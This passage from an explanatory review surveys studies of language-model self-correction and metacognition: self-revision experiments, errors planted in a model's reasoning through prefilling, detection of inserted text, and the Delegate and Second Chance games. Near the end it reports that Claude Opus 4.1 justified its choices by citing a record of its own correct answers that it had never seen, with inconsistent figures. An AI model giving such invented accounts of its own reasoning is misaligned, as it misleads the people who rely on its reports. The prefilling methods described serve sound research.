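| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |

People improved on all three tasks. Every model's film ratings got worse, and the models' other scores hardly moved.

Tao and colleagues then added a resampling baseline to compare revising an answer with answering afresh. Each model did the second pass ten times with its first answer in view and ten times without it. On film ratings, all five models did significantly worse when they could see their first answer. On the maths reasoning task, seeing it made no significant difference for four models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did two points worse.

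The one exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about the order of events, where it scored 54.8% with its first answer in view and 53.0% without it. The paper's text reports no significant gain for any model, but its table lists a p-value of 0.002 for this difference, low enough to survive a correction for all fifteen comparisons. The gain is small, though, and because every run used the same 250 questions, the test can't show whether it would recur on other questions.

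The human results lack this control because no one answered again without seeing an earlier answer, so practice at the task might explain part of the improvement. The second-pass data on agreement between annotators also combine self-revision with peer revision. If the averages in the table do too, some people improved after seeing someone else's answer. Majority votes exaggerate the gain further. On questions about the order of events, the human majority rose from 44.8% to 58.0%, but the second vote used about seven answers per question, compared with about three in the first.

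The wording of the second-pass prompt may also have reduced accuracy. Even when revising their own answers, models read that the earlier answer was "another annotator's" and had to agree or disagree with it. When Tao and colleagues instead asked the models to change an answer only if they found a specific error, the models revised far fewer film ratings and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some.

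Having agents revise one another's answers helps to separate poor revision from poor first answers. People rarely made answers worse on balance, even when they revised film ratings that were better than their own. Models made one another's film ratings worse but mostly improved people's, which had started further from the truth. Tao and colleagues infer that a revising model moves an answer towards the one it would usually give, which helps only if its usual answer is better.

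The models did have some ability to recognise their errors. On the reasoning task they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, though on film ratings the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. Under the revision formula, a model can be this selective and still gain nothing. DeepSeek-R1 started at 94.8%, so to break even it had to fix wrong answers at 18 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. Changing a wrong answer also often produces another wrong answer. In Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade's *Detection Without Correction* (2026), five models, including GPT-4.1, revised their own answers to maths and science questions, and 65% to 89% of the changed answers were wrong, depending on the model and the questions.

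Tao and colleagues separated finding an error from fixing it by telling each model whether its first answer on the reasoning task was right, without revealing the correct option. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix 33.3% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, while GPT-4o, at 33.4%, did no better than guessing. Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-405B fixed only about 17%, perhaps because they often repeated an answer they had just been told was wrong. The hint still made every model more accurate than unaided revision did, by 1.1 to 7.4 points. Much of this gain came from the models keeping at least 97% of the answers they were told were right.

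Asking a model whether its answer is right is a poor substitute for this test. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but fixed only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and fixed 29.1%. Ranking the two by detection alone would put GPT-3.5 ahead, although the Claude model fixed a slightly larger share of its errors.

In an appendix, Tao and colleagues repeated the self-revision test on the reasoning task with two newer models. Averaged over five runs, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.78% to 96.36% and GPT-5.2's from 84.21% to 83.14%. These losses are small, and the appendix gives no resampling baseline for them. The results suggest that newer models can also fail to improve through self-revision, but one task is too little evidence to conclude how they revise in general.

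### Whether a second look needs new information

Tao and colleagues use information theory to explain their results. A model that revises its answer without outside help has only the question and its first answer to work from. They argue that revision can't reduce the model's uncertainty because neither adds new information about the correct answer.

But people improved in self-revision, and they had no new information either. This does not decisively refute the claim, because the control is missing. A more basic objection is that a maths question usually contains everything needed to determine its answer. A model that gets it wrong has failed to work something out, and more work might correct the mistake. If revision could never help without new information, neither could thinking for longer before the first answer.

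The argument relies on a sound theorem, the data-processing inequality, by which processing data can't increase the information they contain about something else. But *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that this limits only the total information, and that more computation can improve access to what is already there. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a different quantity, based on what an observer with limited computing power can extract, which computation can increase. For example, decoding a message adds no information to it, but most readers can use the information only after it is decoded.

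The measurements don't test the theorem directly, either. Tao and colleagues define information gain as a form of mutual information, which can never be negative, but they measure a change in accuracy or error on a logarithmic scale, which can be negative. They acknowledge that this measure adds no evidence beyond the scores themselves. The negative "information gain" on film ratings therefore means only that the ratings became less accurate.

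A better predictor of success may be whether checking an answer is easier than finding one. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of task. One was SAT, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula clause by clause. All five models improved on SAT. Mistral Large fixed half its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, that figure reached 13.25%, and two of the five models got slightly worse.

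Revision helped more on the parts of BBEH whose answers two language models judged easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh attempt, so part of the gain may come from having a second try. But on SAT the models very rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one, which suggests that they were checking their answers, since a model that ignored its first answer would make this mistake more often.

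Training can also make a model better at revising its first answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that after writing a proof, their model tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then rewarded the model for judging its own proofs accurately as well as for writing good ones. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model's proofs improved substantially as the limit on successive attempts rose from one to eight. The model had learned to criticise its work from external feedback during training, but it used only its own criticism while revising. The group's own verifier graded these proofs, so the measured gain depends on that verifier's reliability.

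Models trained to reason at length may reach an answer and reconsider it before replying, so the first answer they submit may not be the first they reached. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined this reasoning in eight models. Over 90% of the reflections that followed a first candidate answer confirmed it, and in most cases under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. An experimenter who compares only the submitted answers will miss these corrections.

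### Trick questions under explicit rules

Apart from the film ratings, most of the tasks above have answers that are either right or wrong. *Illusions of reflection* used a task with strict rules but countless acceptable answers. Eight models from 2024 and 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, had to supply trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check their first impulse. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

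A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer, a single right answer, clear wording and fairly simple maths. It also could not copy or slightly alter a question from the published tests. In half of the 64 sessions the model had to invent four questions, and in the other half it had to find four existing trick questions. Only 59 of the 256 first attempts were valid.

The model then retried each failed question in four ways. In three of them, it first wrote itself an explanation of the failure, a list of keywords or a set of instructions, and the fourth was a plain retry. The average pass rate per session rose from 0.230 to 0.441. The model learned which questions had failed, so this was not unaided self-correction. The scoring follows Renze and Guven's method, which does not retry correct answers, so again the pass rate could not fall.

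The resampling formula gives a rough idea of what a second try alone would achieve:

| | First pass rate | Expected from a fresh try at each failure | Observed after the second attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing questions | 0.172 | 0.31 | 0.281 |
| Finding questions | 0.289 | 0.49 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.230 | 0.41 | 0.441 |

By this estimate, a fresh try accounts for most of the overall gain. Reflection appears to have helped when the models searched for existing questions but not when they invented new ones. The estimate is probably somewhat high because it assumes a model is as likely to succeed after a failure as it was at first. The plain retry is a more direct comparison, and it did about as well as the keywords and the instructions. Written explanations had the highest average, but for six of the eight models their advantage over the other methods was not statistically significant.

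Of the 120 first failures that the researchers sorted into categories, 97 were followed by the same fault. Such repeats are likely by chance when one kind of fault is very common. For example, if nine in ten bad questions were copies of published ones, two bad questions picked at random would usually share that fault.

To estimate the chance rate, the researchers shuffled the fault labels of the 567 failed second attempts 10,000 times, within each combination of task and reflection type. The shuffled labels matched the original fault 74.7% of the time, while the real ones matched 85.4% of the time, so the models repeated their faults about 11 percentage points more often than chance predicts. Part of this excess may reflect differences between models, because the shuffling mixed labels from different models. If one model usually copies questions and another usually makes them too complicated,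 each will tend to repeat its own fault.

This repeat rate excludes the second attempts that succeeded, a little over a quarter of the total, so a model could repair most of its faults and still have a high repeat rate among the rest. With the same limit, the measure could also be used for agents that keep a record of their failures and should avoid repeating them in later attempts.

Stating the rule may achieve little, as one case shows. While looking for existing questions, o4-mini considered a well-known puzzle about a patch of lily pads that keeps doubling in size. In its reasoning, the model noted that it must not use questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, but wrongly concluded that this puzzle was not one of them. It submitted the puzzle, was informed that it had failed, and submitted it again with the same justification.

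These results depend on the judgments of three language models, which were also among the eight being tested. A question failed if any of the three rejected it on any rule. On a sample of the questions, the judges' agreement with human labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the two human coders was only 0.55 before they discussed their differences, so some of the rules were hard for people as well as models to apply.

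Judging errors can make a model appear to correct itself. If the judges wrongly reject a good question, the model gets another try, and an equally good replacement may pass even though the first question needed no repair. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a known error. Or they could keep the trick questions but send all of them back, valid and invalid, without revealing which had failed. The models would then have to find the faulty questions themselves, and the pass rate could fall as well as rise.

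## Errors planted in the model's own reasoning

A model that leaves its answer unchanged may have checked it and found nothing wrong, or may never have checked it. Planting an error ensures that there is something to find, and the experimenter knows its location and type. The experimenter can also present the same error as the model's own work or as someone else's. If the model corrects the error only when it is presented as someone else's, the model evidently knew enough to correct it in its own work.

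Planting an error is easy because a language model works by continuing text. The experimenter stops the model partway through its reasoning, inserts an error, and has it continue from the altered version. Researchers call this prefilling. The error appears as part of the model's own reasoning, and nothing in the conversation marks the change.

### One altered step

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven open-weight models could correct errors planted in their own reasoning. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours each week and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. She works 45 hours, so she earns $400 plus 5 × $12, or $460.

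The model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution (a token is a word or part of a word). A second model then alters the reasoning, in this case by changing the overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5, which makes overtime pay $15 an hour instead of $12. The first model continues from the altered text, and a grader compares its final answer with the correct one.

The model can continue in three ways. With no repair, it multiplies 5 hours by the incorrect $15 and answers $475. In a silent repair, it uses the correct $12 without comment and answers $460. In an open repair, it points out the mistake before recalculating. Llama 3.3 70B did this, noting that the problem gives a rate of 1.2, not 1.5.

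The final answer shows whether the error survived, but not whether the model corrected it silently or openly. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) sorted about 21,000 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, into these three classes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model carried the error through to the answer in 3.9% of continuations, reached the right answer silently in 94.5% and corrected the error openly in 1.6%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the figures were 40.9%, 37.4% and 21.7%.

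A language model did much of this sorting, and the split between silent and open repair depended heavily on its prompt. Across four versions of the prompt, the share of successful repairs labeled silent ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97% of a sample but with the published labels on only 76%, mostly because they saw no open correction where the labels recorded one. The share of errors that survived was more reliable, though on a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard the annotators put it at 24%, compared with 44% in the published labels.

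A model that reaches the right answer without mentioning the planted error may never have relied on the altered step, which is why Jia and Mu call this outcome "silent bypass". It was by far the most common outcome on the easiest problems. A task that counts every right answer as self-correction would therefore credit many models that had ignored their own written reasoning.

### The same error from the model or from a user

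*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) presents each error twice, once in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, and once in the user's message, to which the model writes a new reply. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions (such as 1 + 1, with the wrong answer 3), 1,313 GSM8K problems with an error planted in the reasoning, and 448 harder maths problems with real errors made by language models. The table shows how often, on average, 14 open-weight models reached the right answer, none in a reasoning mode.

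| | Error in the model's reply | Same error from a user | Error in the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines a model's blind spot as 1 − (accuracy when an error is in its own reply ÷ accuracy when the same error comes from a user). Llama-3.1-8B solved 65.2% of the school maths problems when the error came from a user and 1.9% when it was in the model's own reply, a blind spot of 97%. The average blind spot over all models and problem sets was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average by 89.3%, and adding "But" or "However" had smaller benefits.

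Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In ordinary collections of example replies, the typical reply contains no words like "wait" or "hold on", while the typical reply in two large collections written by reasoning models contains 30 to 170 of them. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had almost no blind spot.

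However, the two conditions differ in more than who made the error. A model answering a user starts a new reply and can work through the problem from scratch, while a model continuing its own reply is already committed to a line of reasoning. On the trivial questions, the planted answer is complete, so the model can stop there, and "Wait" removes that option. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of role from the effect of position in the conversation.

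Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so the scores measure how many wrong answers a model fixes but not how many right answers it would change to wrong ones. A model that always rejected what came before "Wait" could score very well. Adding "Wait" after correct answers too would show how many of them the model makes wrong.

### Two studies with similar numbers

Silver and colleagues draw a much more hopeful conclusion than Tsui, reporting "robust" self-correction even in models without special training for it. With their reasoning unaltered, all seven models solved between 88% and 96% of GSM8K problems. After an alteration, the three smallest solved 9% to 12%, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B about 42% and 43%, and the reasoning models QwQ and R1 66% and 89%. "Robust" is a generous description, since accuracy fell sharply for every model except R1.

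Tsui's experiment also included two of these models. With an error planted in its own GSM8K reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B reached the right answer 27.5% of the time in Tsui's test and 43.1% in Silver and colleagues'. Qwen 2.5 72B did so 58.0% and 41.8% of the time. The two models' averages are almost identical, at 43% in Tsui's test and 42% in Silver and colleagues'. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the baseline. Tsui compares the results with the 88% that models achieve when a user makes the error, while Silver and colleagues compare them with earlier findings that models can hardly correct themselves without help.

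On harder maths the results do differ. The same two models recovered from 25% and 15% of the errors in Tsui's set, but 52% and 54% in Silver and colleagues'. Several features of the designs could explain this:

- Silver and colleagues altered only the first 100 tokens, which on a long problem leaves most of the solution still to write.
- Some of their alterations contradict the question, as in Eliza's case, so rereading it is enough to find the error. Tsui's harder set uses mistakes that a model had found plausible enough to make.
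- Silver and colleagues scored only the final answer, so an alteration that did no harm would count as a recovery.

The kind of alteration can affect results more than the choice of model does. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 2 27B recovered on only 12% of GSM8K problems, while the smaller Gemma in Jia and Mu's experiment avoided the planted error 96% of the time on the same benchmark. One of Jia and Mu's alterations swaps an operator, for example changing "3 + 2 = 5" to "3 − 2 = 5". The result is still 5, so a model that continues from it will be right without having noticed the error. Repair rates are therefore hard to interpret without examples of the planted errors.

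Newer models seem to be less affected by errors planted in their reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), arithmetic errors reduced accuracy by 18% on average, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3 235B.

### What reflective passages change

Reasoning models often write "Wait" without prompting, but *First Try Matters* found that most reflections after a first answer only confirm it. In that study, reflections used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

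A small gain from reflection can still mean that a model fixed a meaningful share of its errors, because most first answers are already correct. If a model's first answers are right 80% of the time and reflection adds 3 points, it has corrected at least 15% of its errors. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is stronger evidence of a weakness. Training two other models on examples with more reflection raised accuracy by about 4 points, but only 0.3 points came from later corrections and the rest came from better first answers.

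d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the reasoning. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on maths, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and collected over a million reasoning traces. About 6.3% contained a change of strategy, and these traces were usually less accurate than the rest. That doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model may do it mainly when it is already failing.

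They also prompted the models to try again, with "Wait, we need to reconsider", when entropy was high. Entropy measures a model's uncertainty, and is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The prompt raised accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems by 8.4 points. Some of this gain could come from trying again, since an unusually uncertain attempt may just have been unlucky. Still, the result suggests that uncertainty contained useful information that the models did not act on unprompted.

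Counting changed answers also misses some useful reflection. *AhaPro* (2026), which uses rebus puzzles, notes that a model may reinterpret a clue or rule out a candidate without yet reaching the right answer, and that a new answer may come from reasoning that is no better. The length of the reasoning is also a poor measure of useful reflection. A Claude Opus model had 197 events that the benchmark classes as functional "aha" events in about 124,000 characters of reasoning, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had 148 in about 597,000.

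### Steering reflection

Researchers can also try to change how much a model reflects by changing its activations. They record the activations in two situations, such as just after "Wait" and just after "Answer", average them for each situation, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a direction in activation space. Adding it while the model runs, which researchers call steering, pushes the model towards behaving as it does in the first situation, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

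Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, gave two small models maths problems followed by flawed reasoning and one final word or symbol. Accuracy depended strongly on that ending:

| Ending | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check" | 39.7% | 58.6% |
| A neutral symbol | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| "Answer", "Result" or "Output" | 5.1% | 14.7% |

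Steering towards the first group generally raised accuracy, but by less than the words themselves did. Steering away from it had a larger effect. The direction also helped to find new prompts, including "Oops", with which Gemma3-4B solved 70.3% of the problems.

Chang and colleagues conclude that reflection is easier to suppress than to induce. But words such as "Answer" mostly prompt a model to stop working, so the direction may partly separate continuing from stopping. The scoring adds to the problem because it accepted any response containing a number that matched the correct answer, which gave a long response full of calculations more chances to match than a bare answer.

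Tsui's steering experiment has a better control. The steering direction was the average difference between the model's activations for an error in its own reply and for the same error from a user. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the user condition raised its accuracy on the school maths problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while the control, a shift of the same size in a random direction, had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along the steering direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

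Jia and Mu had much less success. They could predict from Gemma's activations whether it would carry an error through, but steering along a single direction changed nothing. Steering along eight directions at the strongest setting changed the outcome in 14 of 57 such cases. They derived their directions from what the model went on to do, whereas the other two studies derived theirs by comparing different inputs. An activation pattern can predict a failure without causing it.

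### Whether the model can tell that an error is foreign

The main objection to planted errors is that they are unlike a model's own errors. Tsui tested this by collecting models' own uncorrected mistakes and presenting them as a user's. Llama-3.1-8B fixed 9.9% of its own mistakes on one set of maths problems, compared with 65.2% of the planted errors in GSM8K. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a model's own mistakes come from problems it finds difficult, but Llama still fixed only 12.4% of its own mistakes after Tsui removed the two hardest sources of problems.

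*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in small models trained on planted errors. The training examples contained a wrong step, the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. On small Sudoku puzzles, the trained Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of errors that a version of the same model had made naturally. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural errors and corrected 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the error.

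The planted errors looked like natural ones. For multiplication, the program that produced them could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural errors. But a natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so a second calculation is likely to go wrong in the same way, while a planted error usually falls where the model would have calculated correctly.

A model may also notice that it did not write the planted text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own replies and one another's, and each was most certain about what came next when reading its own replies. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models they tested and grew with size. A large model may therefore treat a planted passage differently without commenting on it, and its apparent self-correction may be partly a response to unfamiliar text.

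Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted passages that argued against a model's stable preferences, for example for blockbuster games over indie ones, and then asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these passages, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text. With the most helpful prompting, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. In a separate test, models that were only asked to continue a conversation almost never mentioned that one of their turns had been replaced.

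An insertion may still affect a model that doesn't mention it, though. When the inserted text was reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in about a quarter of cases while still claiming the text as its own. The style of an insertion mainly affected whether models recognised it, while its content mainly affected whether they went against it. All eight models were far more likely to reject an inserted position if it opposed their usual preference than if it agreed with it. This suggests that the presence of foreign text alone doesn't explain why models change course, although findings about preferences for games may not apply to arithmetic errors.

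As a control, an experimenter who plants errors can also insert correct steps written by another model. If the tested model reworks these as often as the wrong steps, it is probably reacting to their origin, whereas if it repairs only the errors, it is responding to the content of the steps.

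## Delegating a question, or changing an answer one cannot see

An experimenter who plants an error has to put it in text that the model reads, so the model may be reacting to that text rather than judging its own work. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this problem with two games that never show the model its earlier answer to the current question. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. In the Second Chance Game, it learns that its earlier answer was wrong, without seeing that answer, and has to give a different one. Ackerman scores only these choices, because what a model says about its confidence could be scripted.

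### The animal tests behind the games

Animals can't describe their confidence, so psychologists gave them a way to act on it. In *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, Smith, Jackson and Church (2019) describe an early experiment, from 1995, with a dolphin named Natua. His task was to give one response to a 2,100 Hz tone and another to any lower tone. A third response let him skip the trial and move on to an easy one. He skipped most often near 2,085 Hz, where he could barely tell the tones apart, and on those trials he also swam slowly and waggled his head.

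The critics' objection from the first section applies here, since Natua may simply have learned to avoid tones that earned him few rewards. Hampton's 2001 experiment with macaques removed that cue. A monkey saw an image, waited, and then decided whether to take a memory test, and nothing in view could mark the trial as hard. On trials where Hampton showed no image at the start, the monkeys declined the test far more often, although the wait was just as long. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports a later experiment in which monkeys were also more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take.

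The Delegate Game adapts these tests. The Second Chance Game draws on research into whether animals can anticipate their own needs and behaviour. Scrub jays, for example, store food in places where they have learned to expect no breakfast. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* notes that critics doubt whether such behaviour is human-like foresight.

### A round of the Delegate Game

Before either game, each model answers every question on its own. From these baseline answers, the experimenter knows what the model would have said even on the questions it later passes. Ackerman used 447 difficult multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 500 short-answer factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. He also converted each set into the other format, which gave four sets.

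The model then reads a record of 50 other questions. It sees its own baseline answers, ungraded, but for the teammate it sees only whether each answer was right. The teammate is simulated, so the experimenter can set its accuracy. The model next gets a new question and either answers it or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible.

One question asked when an update to the video game *Terraria* had added sawmills. At baseline, Grok 3 had answered May 16, 2011, with an average token probability of 0.74. The record showed that its teammate had got only 5 of 50 questions right, but Grok 3 still delegated the question. A model should delegate only when it is less likely to be right than its teammate, whose chance here was about 10%. Grok 3 should therefore have answered, unless its confidence was badly misplaced.

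Nearly all the models passed more questions to their teammate when the teammate was better, which shows that they could use the record. The evidence of self-evaluation comes from which questions they passed on.

### Removing the surface cues

A model could choose well by delegating any question that looks difficult, like the agent in the first section that flagged every rebooking. Ackerman controls for this by computing the partial correlation between whether the model kept a question and whether its baseline answer was right. This measures how closely the two are related after subtracting what surface cues predict about each. The cues include the question's topic, answer type, human-rated difficulty, length and share of non-alphabetic characters. For some models, Ackerman also controls for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

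With a single cue z, the partial correlation between keeping a question (x) and being right (y) is

(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where each r is an ordinary correlation. Suppose that keeping a question and being right have a correlation of 0.30, and that a cue such as length has a correlation of 0.5 with keeping and 0.4 with being right. The partial correlation is then 0.13, so the cue accounts for more than half of the apparent self-knowledge. For the agent that flagged every rebooking, the type of task fully determines the flag, so nothing is left to correlate.

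This adjustment can't remove a cue that nobody measured, so the result may still be too high. It may also be too low, because adjusting for topic can exclude real self-knowledge. A model that delegates chemistry questions because it is bad at chemistry shows a useful kind of self-knowledge, but the adjusted result doesn't count it. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) points out that people may also rely on external cues when they judge what they know.

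The cues often misled the models. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted passing were associated with higher baseline accuracy. For example, several models passed on more of the factual questions that called for a number, although they did better than average on them.

A model may also pass only because no answer is strong, since the four answers and the option to pass compete for the same output in a multiple-choice round. Subias and colleagues describe the same problem in animal tests, where one remedy is to have the animal decide before the test begins. In a similar version of the Delegate Game, Ackerman had the model first output only whether it would answer, then showed it the question again if it chose to answer. The correlations were smaller but generally remained among the models he retested, all of which had done well in the main game.

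### Weak signals and poor delegation

No model had a partial correlation with correctness above 0.3 on any of the four question sets. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, and newer models tended to do better, but few models showed the effect on every set.

In a made-up example that leaves the cues aside, a model can answer 100 of 200 questions, and it keeps 100 and passes 100 to a teammate. At a correlation of 0.3, it is right on 65 of the questions it keeps and would have been right on 35 of those it passes. A teammate who is right half the time adds 50 correct answers, so the team scores 115, compared with 100 for either player alone. A teammate who is right 30% of the time adds only 30, so the team scores 95, which is less than the model would score alone. The model's self-knowledge is the same in both cases, but it passes too many questions to the weaker teammate.

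Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than both of its members, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases the team scored well below its better member.

Correctness is a rough stand-in for confidence, because a model can be sure and wrong. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also used the entropy of the baseline answer. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision to pass was close to 0.5 for the best model. The models' choices therefore reflected their uncertainty on the baseline more closely than their correctness. This analysis covers only the multiple-choice sets. It also works poorly for reasoning models, because after reasoning they put nearly all their probability on one option, so their entropy hardly varies.

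A low correlation can also come from a reluctance to delegate. Some models seldom passed questions to a teammate, even when the record showed that the teammate had a perfect score. Ackerman suggests that habits instilled in training discourage delegation and may explain GPT-5's weak results. Suppose the model in the example passes only 10 of its 200 questions, and would have got all 10 wrong. All its passes are correct, but its correlation is only 0.23, lower than that of the model that passed 35 questions it could have answered.

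*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same experiments, found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed too few questions, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed too many. The general pattern was the same in a version with no teammate, so misjudging the teammate doesn't seem to be the cause. An experimenter could reduce the effect of a model's reluctance to pass by recording the probability it assigns to passing on each question and calculating an AUROC from those probabilities. A model that rarely passes could then still score well if it assigns higher probabilities to passing on the questions it would get wrong.

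The models' own explanations were a poor guide to how they made these decisions. When the prompt left room for comment, Claude Opus 4.1 often justified its choice by citing its record on the first 50 questions, although it had never seen marks for its answers. It claimed 11 correct answers out of 50 on one occasion and 32 on another. The models' stated confidence was little better as a guide. When Ackerman asked them how sure they were, their ratings generally tracked the surface cues more closely than their decisions in the game did, and tracked the baseline entropy less closely.

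### A round of the Second Chance Game

Suppose a model chose option B at baseline. In a new conversation, it sees the same question, with its earlier answer hidden, and the message "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." It succeeds if it picks anything but B, so it has to work out what it would have said and then avoid saying it. The game includes questions the model originally got right, so the message is sometimes false.

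A new prompt can change an answer by itself. As a control, Ackerman repeats the procedure with a neutral message, "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." If n is the share of answers that change after the neutral message and c the share that change after the model is told it was wrong, the score is

(c − n) / (1 − n)

A model scores 0.33 if it changes 10% of its answers after the neutral message and 40% after the other message, and 1 if it always avoids its old answer. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

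A high score is not enough to show that a model can predict its own answers. A player that picks at random from four options changes its answer 75% of the time. With the same 10% after the neutral message, it would score 0.72, more than any of the models. Ackerman therefore looked for patterns that would distinguish prediction from three other strategies. One pattern is how often the model picks its second choice, the option with the second-highest probability at baseline.

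| Strategy | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Choose at random | After a wrong first answer, the new one is right no more often than chance, and the model picks its second choice no more often than chance |
| Choose something implausible | The model picks its second choice no more often than chance |
| Add noise to the decision | Entropy is higher in the game than at baseline |
| Predict the old answer and avoid it | The model picks its second choice more often than chance |

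Nearly all the models beat chance on questions they had initially got wrong, which rules out random choice. Most also favoured their second choice. In the interim report, GPT-4o moved to it in 73% of its changed answers on the factual questions and Grok 3 in 61%, whereas a random pick from the three remaining options would select it 33% of the time. Entropy fell slightly for GPT-4o but rose for Grok 3, so added noise could explain Grok 3's changes. Only three of the 12 model versions in the final analysis, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, changed their answers on both multiple-choice sets more than the neutral message would explain and in a way that none of the three rival strategies could account for.

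These tests do not rule out a fourth strategy. A model told that its own hidden answer was wrong might assume that the answer was the obvious one, and avoid whatever most players would have said. Since the obvious answer is usually also the model's first choice, it would move to its second choice without knowing anything about itself. One control would be to tell the model that another player's hidden answer was wrong. If the model avoided its own first choice just as often, the original result would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

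The models were also more likely to change answers they had been less certain of at baseline. A player who predicts its own answers should show the opposite pattern, because the answers it is surest to give are the easiest to predict and avoid. Ackerman interprets this as a sign that models simulate themselves differently from people, though no people played the game. A simpler explanation is that the message mostly changes answers that were already unstable.

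Success in one game did not carry over to the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best delegator, but OpenAI's models showed the clearest evidence of success in the Second Chance Game. Grok 3 sometimes passed on a factual question and added the answer it would have given, which was often its baseline answer. On the same questions, it failed to change its answers more often in the Second Chance Game. These results are compatible because a model can write out its answer just by answering again, but it has to foresee that answer to avoid it.

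### Newer models

Ackerman tested 16 models from six companies, including two models that were tested both with and without reasoning. The newest were GPT-5, run without reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025. No one appears to have published a rerun of either game on models from 2026, but two newer experiments are relevant to the results.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on a text game about who knows what. The model plays a character in a room where people move objects between containers and come and go. It may have to name a container's contents after leaving the room while others stayed behind. It can ask a teammate, or pass and rely on what it last saw. A right answer earns one point, and asking loses half a point. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at telling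 when it needed to ask, although recent ones matched people at judging what a teammate knew. With written reasoning, several models reached the human level on both.

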